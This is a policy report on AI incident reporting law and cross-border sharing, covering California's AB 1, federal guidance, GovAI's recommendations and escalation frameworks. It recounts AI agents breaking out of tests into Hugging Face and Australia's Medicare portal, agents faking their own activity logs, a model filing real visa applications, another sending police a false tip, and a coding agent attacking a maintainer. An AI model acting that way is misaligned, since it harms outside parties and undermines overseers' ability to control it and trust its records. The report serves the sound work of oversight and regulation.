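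On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). Two months later the agencies published recommendations for wider incident reporting, mandatory safety standards, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and a power to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model, as summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Newsom had therefore moved well beyond SB 53 and, in some respects, beyond the bill he vetoed in 2024. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*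 (2026).

Bauer-Kahan introduced the resulting bill, AB 1, on 7 December. According to her summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the bill would expand the definition of a critical safety incident to include the summer's losses of control. Developers would have 24 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or make a company disclose information about it. The state would also assign evaluators to work inside the largest developers.

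AB 1 would also change who has to comply. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, it would lower the compute threshold tenfold, to 10^25 operations. It would also define large developers as those spending more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, instead of defining them by revenue. A start-up with an enormous research budget and little revenue would no longer avoid the heaviest duties. But the lower compute threshold would cover many more models, and the state would need enough staff to sort through the early and incomplete reports that come with a 24-hour deadline.

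Mowshowitz reports that the speaker of the assembly is a co-author of the bill, that the attorney general is a sponsor, and that some OpenAI employees have spoken in its favour. He endorses it too, provided that the legislature fixes some technical problems, and says it brings SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place". A companion bill in the state senate, SB 27, goes much further and could limit how quickly companies improve their models.

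Neither bill has become law, so the definition that officials applied in August is still in force. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) warns that the draft federal law, which would suspend state rules on AI development for three years, could conflict with some of California's proposals. New York and Illinois will start applying the same definition on 1 January 2027. New York's new office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so it may be able to close the gap before California does.

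## What an incident report must contain to be useful

A wider legal definition of an incident would bring governments more reports, but officials may learn very little from a report that satisfies the law. A company could truthfully write that one of its agents had reached an outside website but harmed nobody, and that engineers had fixed the problem. Officials could not tell from this why the agent did it or whether another company's agents were likely to do the same, and they would have little worth passing on to another government.

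### Seven design choices

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studies nine American industries that already report incidents: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It describes a reporting system by seven choices, and the table below shows those choices for two channels in American aviation.

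| Choice | Options | Accident investigation | Aviation Safety Reporting System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning or accountability | Finding the cause; the regulator can act separately | Safety learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims, outsiders or governments | Aircraft operators to federal authorities | Pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff to NASA |
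| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Mainly safety | Safety |
| Closeness to harm | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event | Mainly harm events | Mainly hazards and near misses |
| Enforcement | Compulsory or voluntary | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Open | Confidential |
| What follows | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Published findings and possible regulatory action | Warnings and reports shared without names |

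An example shows the four levels of closeness to harm. Suppose a developer overlooks a route from its test network to the internet. The route is a hazard, and running an agent that could use it creates a situation. It is a near miss if the agent enters a stranger's server and leaves without doing damage, and a harm event if it deletes the stranger's files.

The policy goal of a reporting system affects most of the other choices in its design. A government that wants to learn from incidents needs people to admit mistakes, while one that wants to hold companies responsible needs names and the power to punish. Wei and Heim found that systems serving both goals are rare, because people stop volunteering information to an agency that may fine them for it. They suggest that a government with both goals may need separate systems.

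### Why aviation keeps two channels

When an airliner crashes, the operator has to report it, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates. The board cannot fine an airline or ground its aircraft, because regulatory power belongs to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Airlines and manufacturers have a reason to cooperate, since taking part in an investigation gives them access to its findings.

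A pilot who misheard an instruction and nearly landed on an occupied runway can also send a confidential report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs the system for the FAA. NASA removes details that would identify the pilot, and the FAA generally cannot use the report to punish the person who sent it. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

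The confidential aviation system has received more than two million reports since 1975 and has uncovered hazards that no other source revealed. But when the Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar system, also run by NASA, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Having an independent operator was evidently not enough, and the FAA had also involved the aviation industry in the design from the start.

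Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would join a voluntary system as readily as airlines did. AI developers compete fiercely and guard technical details. Unions help run another of the FAA's reporting programmes, but almost no AI developers' employees have them. Confidentiality would also be harder, because there are so few frontier developers that removing a company's name from an account of an unusual incident may not hide which company it was. A system closer to the pilots' would take reports from individual engineers, who could describe their own mistakes without asking their employer's lawyers.

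### Which events to collect, and from whom

Near misses provide most of the material for learning. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, there are up to 300 near misses for every harm event. At that ratio, a country with five harmful AI incidents a year could have as many as 1,500 near misses. That would be enough to show investigators which safeguards keep failing, but too many for a small office to handle.

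In most industries, companies must therefore report severe events, while people can report near misses voluntarily. Mandatory reporting can produce a lot of information. By one estimate, manufacturers legally required to report submit about 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's central database.

But the duty has to be precise. When American car-safety rules were vague about which documents manufacturers had to hand over, some manufacturers denied that a defect existed or that it concerned safety. One of them later recalled its cars for the same defect. In cybersecurity, some state laws exempted thefts of encrypted data from notification, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had taken the key too. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

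People outside AI companies also learn about incidents. A study of aircraft striking birds and other wildlife estimated that the FAA received reports of 91% of collisions. Most came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. AI incident reporting needs similarly varied sources, because a victim may notice an attack before the developer does, as Hugging Face did. But victims may not think to tell a government. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, and only 10% told a public authority. A national system should therefore require AI companies to accept outsiders' reports and pass on the serious ones.

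Having several reporting channels can be a burden if nobody connects them. US cybersecurity has at least 45 federal reporting requirements across 22 agencies. AI companies could soon face a smaller version of this problem. From January 2027, a large developer would have to notify one office in California, one in New York, two in Illinois and the EU's AI Office if an incident met every law's definition. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center is a better model. It takes reports of oil spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity in one place and sends each report to the right agency.

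### GovAI's seven recommendations

In September 2026, Zaheed Kara's GovAI brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* applied the lessons of the Hugging Face break-in to reporting law. Each of its seven recommendations addresses a weakness in how such incidents are reported or investigated.

1. **Make near misses reportable.** A model that escapes without hurting anyone can expose the same faulty control as one that causes a disaster.
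2. **Cover training, evaluation and internal use.** The Hugging Face break-in began in an internal test, and the EU's rules may exempt some incidents of this kind.
3. **Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses.** METR and Redwood investigated only because OpenAI let them, and they agreed to leave some questions out.
4. **Make agents easier to trace to their developer.** Hugging Face stopped the intrusion several days before OpenAI connected it to its own test. A victim who cannot identify an agent's developer does not know whom to ask for help.
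5. **Specify the data that developers must preserve.** An investigator cannot reconstruct an agent's actions from records that the company never kept.
6. **Test safe harbors, which protect companies that report early and candidly.** Without them, a company may wait for its lawyers or disclose as little as possible.
7. **Require a plan to fix the failure, check that the company carries it out, and share the lessons.** Other developers may have the same weakness, and the EU does not require companies to share what they learn routinely.

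Tracing and data preservation are the most urgent of the seven because they have to be in place before an incident happens. A legislature that orders an investigation afterwards cannot recover deleted logs. Near-miss reporting needs the most care. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) reports that many researchers at frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments may have happened over the summer. If every escape required a full investigation, officials would have little time for the most serious ones. Companies could instead send brief, standardised records of minor near misses, and full reports when an agent reached an outside system.

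### The federal guidance of October 2026

A month after GovAI's brief, the US federal standards agency (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) published ten practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, for systems that already exist.

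The guidance covers control incidents, meaning significant uninstructed actions that breach an operator's controls, even when they affect nobody outside the company. Nobody has to decide whether the event increased the risk of a catastrophe, which is the hardest question in California's law. However, "significant" is open to interpretation, and the agencies list severity scores as future work. Until a common scale exists, two companies may grade the same event differently.

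*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an incident at Anthropic that fits the definition well. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. Nobody had hacked the model, and the department said its systems were never compromised, so a report limited to cybersecurity would have left out the event.

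An action does not count as uninstructed if an attacker told the agent to take it, for example by hiding commands in a web page. Such an attack may at first look identical to a failure of the agent itself, so a company needs both a list of what the agent did and the text it had read to tell them apart.

The agencies also define a near miss differently from Wei and Heim, as an event that nearly became a control incident, whether or not harm was close. Wei and Heim define it as an event that nearly caused harm. If an agent enters a stranger's server and leaves without doing damage, that is a control incident under the agencies' guidance but a near miss under Wei and Heim's definition. Anyone combining figures from reporting systems that use different definitions would have to reclassify such cases.

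Hoefer explains that the guidance asks companies to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct the agents' actions, find the root cause and write a report. It also asks them to strengthen their controls before restarting the agents. Tamper resistance matters because OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own activity records during the Hugging Face attack. A log is much better evidence if the agent it describes cannot write to it.

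Many companies that use AI could not yet follow this advice. In slides for NIST, Amazon Web Services (2026) reports that customers lack records such as prompts and answers, model versions and traces of agents' decisions. It warns, "If not collected before the incident, it does not exist." The government is also still working on the subject. NIST's bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 people, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists evidence collection and information sharing among the areas for future work.

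The guidance is voluntary. A company that ignores it commits no offence, although a court might use it as one measure of reasonable care.

### The White House's demand

The White House has demanded more than the guidance does. In October its new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and remedy any harm quickly. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". At its first formal meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents.

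According to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, the task force has no statutory authority. But the government can pressure companies in other ways. In an interview described in The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, Michael threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against companies that did not cooperate.

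This may bring in reports of serious incidents, which a company would struggle to hide for long, but it is a poor way to learn about near misses. Confidential aviation reports went to NASA because NASA could not punish the people who sent them, whereas the official designing the AI process has threatened to restrict the companies' business. Michael's process could still direct urgent notices to the task force and voluntary reports to an agency with no power over developers, such as NIST.

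### Three dates in Philadelphia

In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected this in late September, and the police learned of it in early October. Hoefer reports that the police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the incident. The criticism combines two delays with different causes. Anthropic took about two months to detect the incident and much less time to report it to the police.

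Suppose the tip arrived on 20 July, Anthropic noticed it on 25 September and the police heard on 5 October. The delay would be 77 days, including 67 before anyone at the company knew. A rule requiring notification within 72 hours of detection would have saved only seven days, while checking the model's outgoing messages every day could have saved more than two months.

California's 15-day limit also starts at discovery. This is fair, since nobody can report an unknown event, but it gives a company that rarely checks its logs more time than one that checks them daily. A report should therefore state when the incident occurred and when the company detected it, and explain any long gap. Regulators could then compare how quickly companies notice their agents' mistakes. They would also need the original alerts, because a company might date its "discovery" from the meeting where managers accepted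 what an engineer had seen weeks earlier.

The report must also say who was notified on each date. The federal guidance treats coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and informing the public as separate practices. The Philadelphia police needed to know at once, so that detectives would not waste time on a false lead, while a regulator studying the cause could have waited for a fuller account.

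### A first notice and a full report

Companies can seldom explain an incident within 72 hours. Wei and Heim suggest phased reporting for severe incidents, in which a company sends a short notice soon after discovery and adds its findings later. The notice should tell officials whether they need to act:

- which model was involved and who was operating it
- when the incident began, when the company detected it and how
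- which people or systems it affected, and whether the company has told them
- whether the agent is still running or could do the same thing again

The full report should let somebody outside the company understand and check the explanation:

- the agent's task, its instructions and what it had permission to do
- a reconstruction of its actions, including any gaps in the logs
- which controls failed, and what finally stopped the agent
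- what the company changed, and how it tested the change

The reason the agent stopped is especially important in a near miss. If an automatic control blocked it, other companies may want to copy that control. If an engineer caught it by happening to look at the right screen, the company was lucky and the next agent may get further. A common format, like the one the OECD has developed for AI incidents, would make such reports easier to compare.

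### Candid reports and lawsuits

A report this detailed could help somebody sue or prosecute the company that wrote it, because plaintiffs and prosecutors want the same facts as people trying to prevent the next incident. Hoefer notes that a candid account may reveal what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew.

Fear of liability already discourages reporting in other industries. In a survey of healthcare providers cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected their reports from discovery, the process by which one side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. The physicians were predicting their own behavior and might have acted differently in practice. As with product risks, fear of lawsuits may also lead companies to put less in writing.

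The usual way to encourage companies to report is a safe harbor, a rule that protects them from some legal consequences if they do. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, it suggests that developers pay a deposit when they join and get it back in stages if they participate in good faith. The deposit gives them a reason to keep reporting without taking away anyone's right to sue.

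How much a safe harbor weakens accountability depends on what it protects. Suppose OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face break-in under a safe harbor and Hugging Face had then sued for its losses. If the rule kept only the report out of court, Hugging Face could still demand OpenAI's logs and question its engineers, so it would lose a convenient summary but could still pursue its case. If the rule barred the lawsuit, Hugging Face would bear its own losses from an attack by somebody else's agents.

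American aviation law protects reports without blocking lawsuits. People suing over a crash cannot use the NTSB's official accident report, which contains its conclusions about the cause, but they can use its investigators' factual reports. An AI law could similarly exclude a company's analysis of its mistakes from lawsuits while leaving the underlying records available. This would work much better with the duty to preserve data that GovAI recommends, because otherwise the protected report might be the only good record.

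Wider protection would be risky because accountability can also prevent harm. Wei and Heim cite research finding that identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1% where companies had to report breaches to state attorneys general, possibly because the duty deterred careless practices. Granting immunity to companies that reported breaches might have weakened that deterrent. A company could also continue a dangerous practice and stay protected by reporting it every few months.

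The case for protecting reports of near misses is much stronger, because no victim loses compensation. But the protection should lapse if the company hid the event, misled investigators or failed to make the repairs it promised. When serious harm occurs, the narrower rule should apply, which keeps the company's analysis out of court but leaves the company open to lawsuits and penalties.

Nobody knows how many more incidents AI companies would report under either rule, so GovAI has good reason to recommend a pilot. The pilot's organisers could compare the reports they receive with incidents that victims and researchers discover independently. If outsiders kept finding serious incidents that companies had known about but not reported, the protection would be bringing in too little information to justify the accountability the public loses.

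## Sharing serious incident reports across borders

An AI agent can break into a computer abroad as easily as one in its developer's own country, so an incident report may not reach the government that most needs it. In September 2026 Australia learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into one of its government websites almost three months earlier.

### The Medicare portal breach

Before dawn on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

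OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox and confirmed on 15 September that the portal had a weakness. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

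The news took about 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to tell anyone in Australia. The Australian government then took nine days to pass the news on to the prime minister's office. A law requiring notification within 72 hours of discovery would have saved at least 26 days.

The known harm was small. OpenAI said in an email that it had reviewed the incident and found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the privacy effects minor, but he was angry enough about the late disclosure to raise the case in a speech at the United Nations and complain to OpenAI's chief executive (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*).

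The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet then led an inquiry. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government, whose procedures worked well for malicious hacking but were not designed for an agent that broke in while doing research. Officials were unsure how novel the incident was, so they did not consider its wider implications early.

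On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One was to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" that would include misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that Albanese also announced a new regulator with power to enforce significant penalties, and that the government plans to introduce a bill in 2027. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) describes a plan for six duties, including prompt notification, for frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia.

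None of this is law yet, and the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). On 18 September, several days before the public heard about the Medicare breach, cmwlsn (2026) had already noted in *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* that Australia's proposed national rules could require companies to report "rogue AI" incidents.

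### The parts of a sharing system

An Australian law would tell Australia about incidents that affect Australia. It would not warn New Zealand that one of its own portals had the same weakness. For that, governments need a way to pass reports to one another, and such a system has five parts:

- common categories, so that two governments mean the same thing by an incident
- escalation criteria, which decide when a company must tell a government, or one government must tell others
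- contact points that somebody watches day and night
- confidentiality rules that the sender trusts
- a duty on the recipient to act on what it learns

The categories used to report incidents have received the most work. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, found that laws and databases differ on whether near misses count as incidents and whether an incident requires actual harm. In 2025 it published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, including what happened, who was harmed and how, the economic sector, and the AI system's data, model and task. Countries can use it while keeping their own laws.

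Suppose AI agents enter 40 foreign servers in a year and leave each one without doing damage. A government that counts only harmful incidents would report none, while one that counts every control incident would report 40. If both filled in the OECD's criteria for each event, a third government could compare their records. But a common form does not specify which events governments must record, who receives the form or how soon.

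Contact points would be the easiest part to set up. OpenAI's warning lay unread because the company sent it to an inbox that staff checked once a day. The International Health Regulations, the World Health Organization's rules on outbreaks, require every country to have a national office that the organisation can reach at all times. Governments could publish a directory of similar contacts for AI incidents without first agreeing on what counts as an incident.

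A duty to act could also be modest. The receiving government might have to confirm receipt within a day, check its own systems for the same weakness and tell the sender what it found. The reply matters because a developer can usually see what its agent did but not what happened to the victim afterwards.

Existing AI law covers confidentiality better than any other part of sharing incident reports across borders. Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary. They must first have a confidentiality arrangement with the other country that guarantees adequate protection. The Act applies the same confidentiality rules to incident reports on the most powerful general-purpose models. If OpenAI had told the AI Office about the Medicare breach in August, the office could have passed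 the confidential details to the Australian government only under such an arrangement.

No such arrangement for AI incidents appears to be public. Even if the EU concluded one with Australia, Article 78(5) would allow the AI Office to share a report but not require it to. California's SB 53 lets officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it does not mention foreign governments.

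### Deciding what to escalate

A government that forwarded every report would bury its partners in minor events. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, drew on rules from public health, finance, cybersecurity and nuclear safety to write eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response:

1. **Causation.** Did AI help to cause the incident?
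2. **Scope.** Does existing law exclude it, for example because it is military?
3. **Immediate escalation.** Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leave the developer's control, or did the developer lose control of the model?
4. **Pattern.** Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, assess them together.
5. **Harm.** What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it on a five-level scale?
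6. **Spread.** Does containing it require countries to work together?
7. **Irreversibility.** Will permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. **Near miss.** Did a narrow escape reveal a failure that could affect other systems or countries?

Each incident is assigned one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means that governments must coordinate, "alert" means that they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means that no international response is needed. An incident that meets the third criterion is escalated at once, even if nobody has been harmed. Most others are escalated only if the harm reaches level 4 or 5 and can spread across borders.

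Gomez and colleagues then worked through ten incidents, asking at each step what evidence would have been available and how slightly different facts would change the result. Five incidents were escalated, two produced alerts and three were discarded.

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent | Escalate |
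| Large numbers of chatbot users showed signs of psychological harm | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence used AI to produce fake news | Escalate |
| A Russian-linked network planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database exposed | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
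| Indian police disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn authorities about a user who later committed a school shooting | Discard |

The framework worked best for sudden, severe incidents with a clear link to AI, such as the espionage campaign. An alert was also a reasonable result for the exposed database. Researchers had got in within three minutes and found about 1.5 million access tokens, so the potential harm was much greater than the actual harm.

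The framework worked less well for harm that accumulates. At the peak, Grok's users produced about 6,700 images an hour. Individually, these images fell below the threshold, and the framework caught them only because the fourth criterion groups related incidents. Even then, neither the images nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any category. Both scored level 3 in several categories, but the scale has no rule for adding these scores, so another assessor could have followed the same steps and decided not to escalate.

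The psychological harm raised another difficulty because it was continuous. OpenAI reported that about 0.07% of its weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Harm on this scale always crosses borders, so the framework would either escalate it permanently or ignore it. Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing from banks, which expect some fraud every month and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set limit. Governments might, for instance, treat 0.07% as the baseline and require a report if the figure passed 0.1%. Developers would first have to measure the same thing in the same way, which they do not yet do.

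The ricin plot failed the framework's first criterion because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. But Indian investigators might need a foreign developer's records to find out whether the suspects had used its model. Requiring evidence of causation before governments cooperate could prevent investigators from getting that evidence. It would be safer to send a confidential query whenever AI involvement is plausible and the possible harm is extreme.

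Ten incidents are also too few to show how often the framework would be wrong, and its designers judged the results themselves. Gomez and colleagues recommend exercises with a wider range of participants. A useful exercise would be to give officials in several countries the same case files, have them work without conferring, and count how often they disagree.

The Medicare breach would probably have produced at least an alert. It arguably met the third criterion, because OpenAI's agent broke into a government server that nobody had told it to attack. However, the incident in which a coding agent attacked a software maintainer led only to an alert, so "loss of control" seems to require more than an agent misbehaving on its own initiative. If the third criterion did not apply, the breach did too little harm to be escalated, but the eighth criterion could still have produced a warning to other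 governments.

### The health regulations' four questions

For almost twenty years, governments have used a simpler test for infectious disease. Under the International Health Regulations, a country must always notify the World Health Organization of a few diseases, such as smallpox and SARS. For other events, Annex 2 lists four questions, and a country must notify if the answer to any two is yes. The table adapts the questions to AI and applies them to the Medicare breach, using what OpenAI knew in August.

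| Annex 2 asks | Adapted to AI | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | Is the harm serious? | Probably not: OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached personal data |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Is the system's behaviour unusual or unexpected? | Yes: an agent given a research task hacked a government website |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Could the same failure affect systems in other countries? | Yes: the developer and the victim were already in different countries, and similar agents could reach websites anywhere |
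| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Are other governments likely to restrict the model or the company? | Probably not |

Two answers are yes, so this test would have required notification. The health regulations give a country 48 hours to assess an urgent event and 24 more to notify. If OpenAI had also had 72 hours to tell the American government, Australia could have heard by 18 August. That would have been six days after OpenAI recorded the breach and 23 days before its email, but still 60 days after the breach.

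The result depends heavily on the second question. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, so an official could have argued in August that a hack by one of its agents was no longer unexpected. Only one answer would then be yes, and nobody would have had to tell Australia. The Australian review found that real officials had the same doubt about novelty, and that it slowed them down. The question will also become less useful as break-ins by agents become more common, because each one will seem less unusual.

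The third question has the opposite problem, because the answer for AI will nearly always be yes. Developers run the same model for users all over the world, whereas a disease may stay in one valley. One more yes would be enough to require notification. Governments could narrow the question by asking whether the failure is likely to affect another country before the developer fixes it.

Adapting the test also means deciding who must notify. For an outbreak, the country where the disease appears must do so. Australia could not have reported the Medicare breach because it did not know about it, so the duty would have had to fall on the United States, where OpenAI is based. The American government would in turn have needed a report from OpenAI, and an international test is of little use if national law does not require that first report. California's law almost certainly did not, since officials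 had decided that even the Hugging Face break-in fell below its threshold.

Countries also have reasons not to report incidents. After South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, many governments banned flights from southern Africa within days. A government that reports a failure by one of its AI companies might expect other countries to block the company's products. Governments could reduce this fear by agreeing that a prompt report will not by itself be grounds for a ban.

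### What governments have signed

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway, with a group of other governments, published a statement asking governments to share reports of serious safety incidents (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They also asked governments to coordinate standards, companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before release, and UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance.

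Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed the statement, including those of Germany, Canada, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. Albanese signed about two days after his office learned of the Medicare breach. The leaders of the United States, China, the United Kingdom and France had not signed, although the statement remained open to other leaders.

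Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made a more practical proposal on 28 October, at a virtual leaders' meeting hosted by Finland and Norway. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) describes a voluntary trial in which governments, businesses and other users of AI would report serious failures, including those that caused no harm. Participants would first agree on categories and what to record, then look for secure ways to exchange reports, and later decide whether a wider arrangement could work.

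Wong wants reports from users because most current information on frontier AI safety comes from the developers. User reports would help in cases like the Hugging Face break-in, which the victim noticed first, but they would not have helped with Medicare, because Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion. A pilot that relied only on users would miss incidents they don't notice, so developers should take part as well.

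Finland and Norway said that experts from interested countries would continue the discussion, but they gave no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted Wong's pilot.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries and ten companies signed it, among them France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

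One advantage of the Paris Call over the leaders' statement in September is that some of the companies that hold the information have made the promise themselves. OpenAI's delay in the Medicare case shows why a deadline matters. Without one, a company could wait 29 days after discovering a breach and still say it had shared an alert.

Neither declaration creates a legal duty, and Wong's pilot is only a proposal. Binding rules on AI incidents still come only from national governments and the EU. They require companies to report to their regulators but do not require those regulators to warn anyone abroad. The United States and China, home to most frontier developers, have discussed a separate channel for AI incidents.

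### Trade secrets and unrepaired weaknesses

Companies may object that a report sent to one government could reach many others, and eventually a competitor. A full account of an incident can reveal how a developer trains its agents or what an unreleased model can do. Confidentiality arrangements reduce this risk, but each extra recipient makes a leak more likely.

The Medicare email suggests that a warning can be useful without revealing many secrets. OpenAI wrote that its model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The email also listed what the model had read and said it had created a small test file. This was enough for Services Australia to start looking for the weakness, and it revealed almost nothing about how OpenAI builds its models. An explanation of why the model behaved this way would be more sensitive, but other governments seldom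 need that in the first few days.

The email was more dangerous to Australia than to OpenAI, because it described a weakness that nobody had yet repaired. If OpenAI had sent the same text to 20 governments on 10 September, officials in all of them could have known how to get into the portal five days before Services Australia confirmed the problem. Some governments might have been tempted to use the information, and others might have failed to keep it secret.

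A sharing system can avoid this by sending different information to different recipients. The affected government should get the full technical details immediately. Other governments should get a short alert that names the developer and the type of failure, so they can check their own systems. They should get the technical details once the victim has repaired the weakness. If the same weakness exists in widely used software, this delay leaves other countries exposed, so somebody must be able to shorten it. The software's maker and the affected government could decide together how long the delay should be, up to a fixed limit of perhaps two weeks.

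Some details should never be shared widely. If a model gave someone working instructions for a biological weapon, other governments would need to know that its safeguards had failed and how to recognise similar requests, but not the instructions themselves. Governments that distrust each other will share even less. A small group of allies could exchange full reports and send brief alerts to everyone else.

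Legal protection is harder to move across borders. The Australian review recommends that the government explore protections for companies that report incidents and near misses. These would be modelled on existing "Limited Use" rules, which restrict how agencies can use what a company tells them about a cyber incident. The review also recommends that officials consider making it a crime for a developer to fail to prevent harm by an AI model if the developer did not take reasonable steps. Before reporting an incident, a company's lawyers would want to know whether the protections or the criminal offence applied.

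An Australian promise to protect a company's incident report would not bind a prosecutor in California. If Australia forwarded the report to another country, officials there might use it against the company, and other companies would then tell Australia less. A country that receives a report should therefore have to protect it as fully as the sender does. If its own law prevents this, it should get only the facts it needs to protect its systems. Its prosecutors could still gather their own evidence.

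### Countries without frontier developers

Another objection is that the exchange would be unequal. Gomez and colleagues observe that developers hold nearly all the early evidence of most kinds of AI incident. These companies are concentrated in a few countries, so the government of Kenya or Moldova could report what happened to its own hospitals but would depend on others to explain why. It might reasonably ask what it would gain by disclosing its weaknesses.

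A similar dispute arose in public health in 2007, when Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples with the World Health Organization because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In 2011 the organisation's members agreed that manufacturers using shared samples would provide something in return, such as a portion of their vaccines in a pandemic. An AI agreement could work the same way, giving a country that reports an incident the developer's findings about the cause, help with repairs and access to independent evaluators. The September statement is a step towards this, as it calls for countries in all regions to have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.

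A country can also require companies to report to it directly as a condition of doing business there, as Australia plans to do, so that it doesn't have to wait for Washington to forward the reports. But this works only if the company values the market enough to comply. The Australian review recommends encouraging frontier companies to set up research and safety work in the country, partly to increase the government's leverage over them. Moldova has much less to offer, and a developer could stop serving it.

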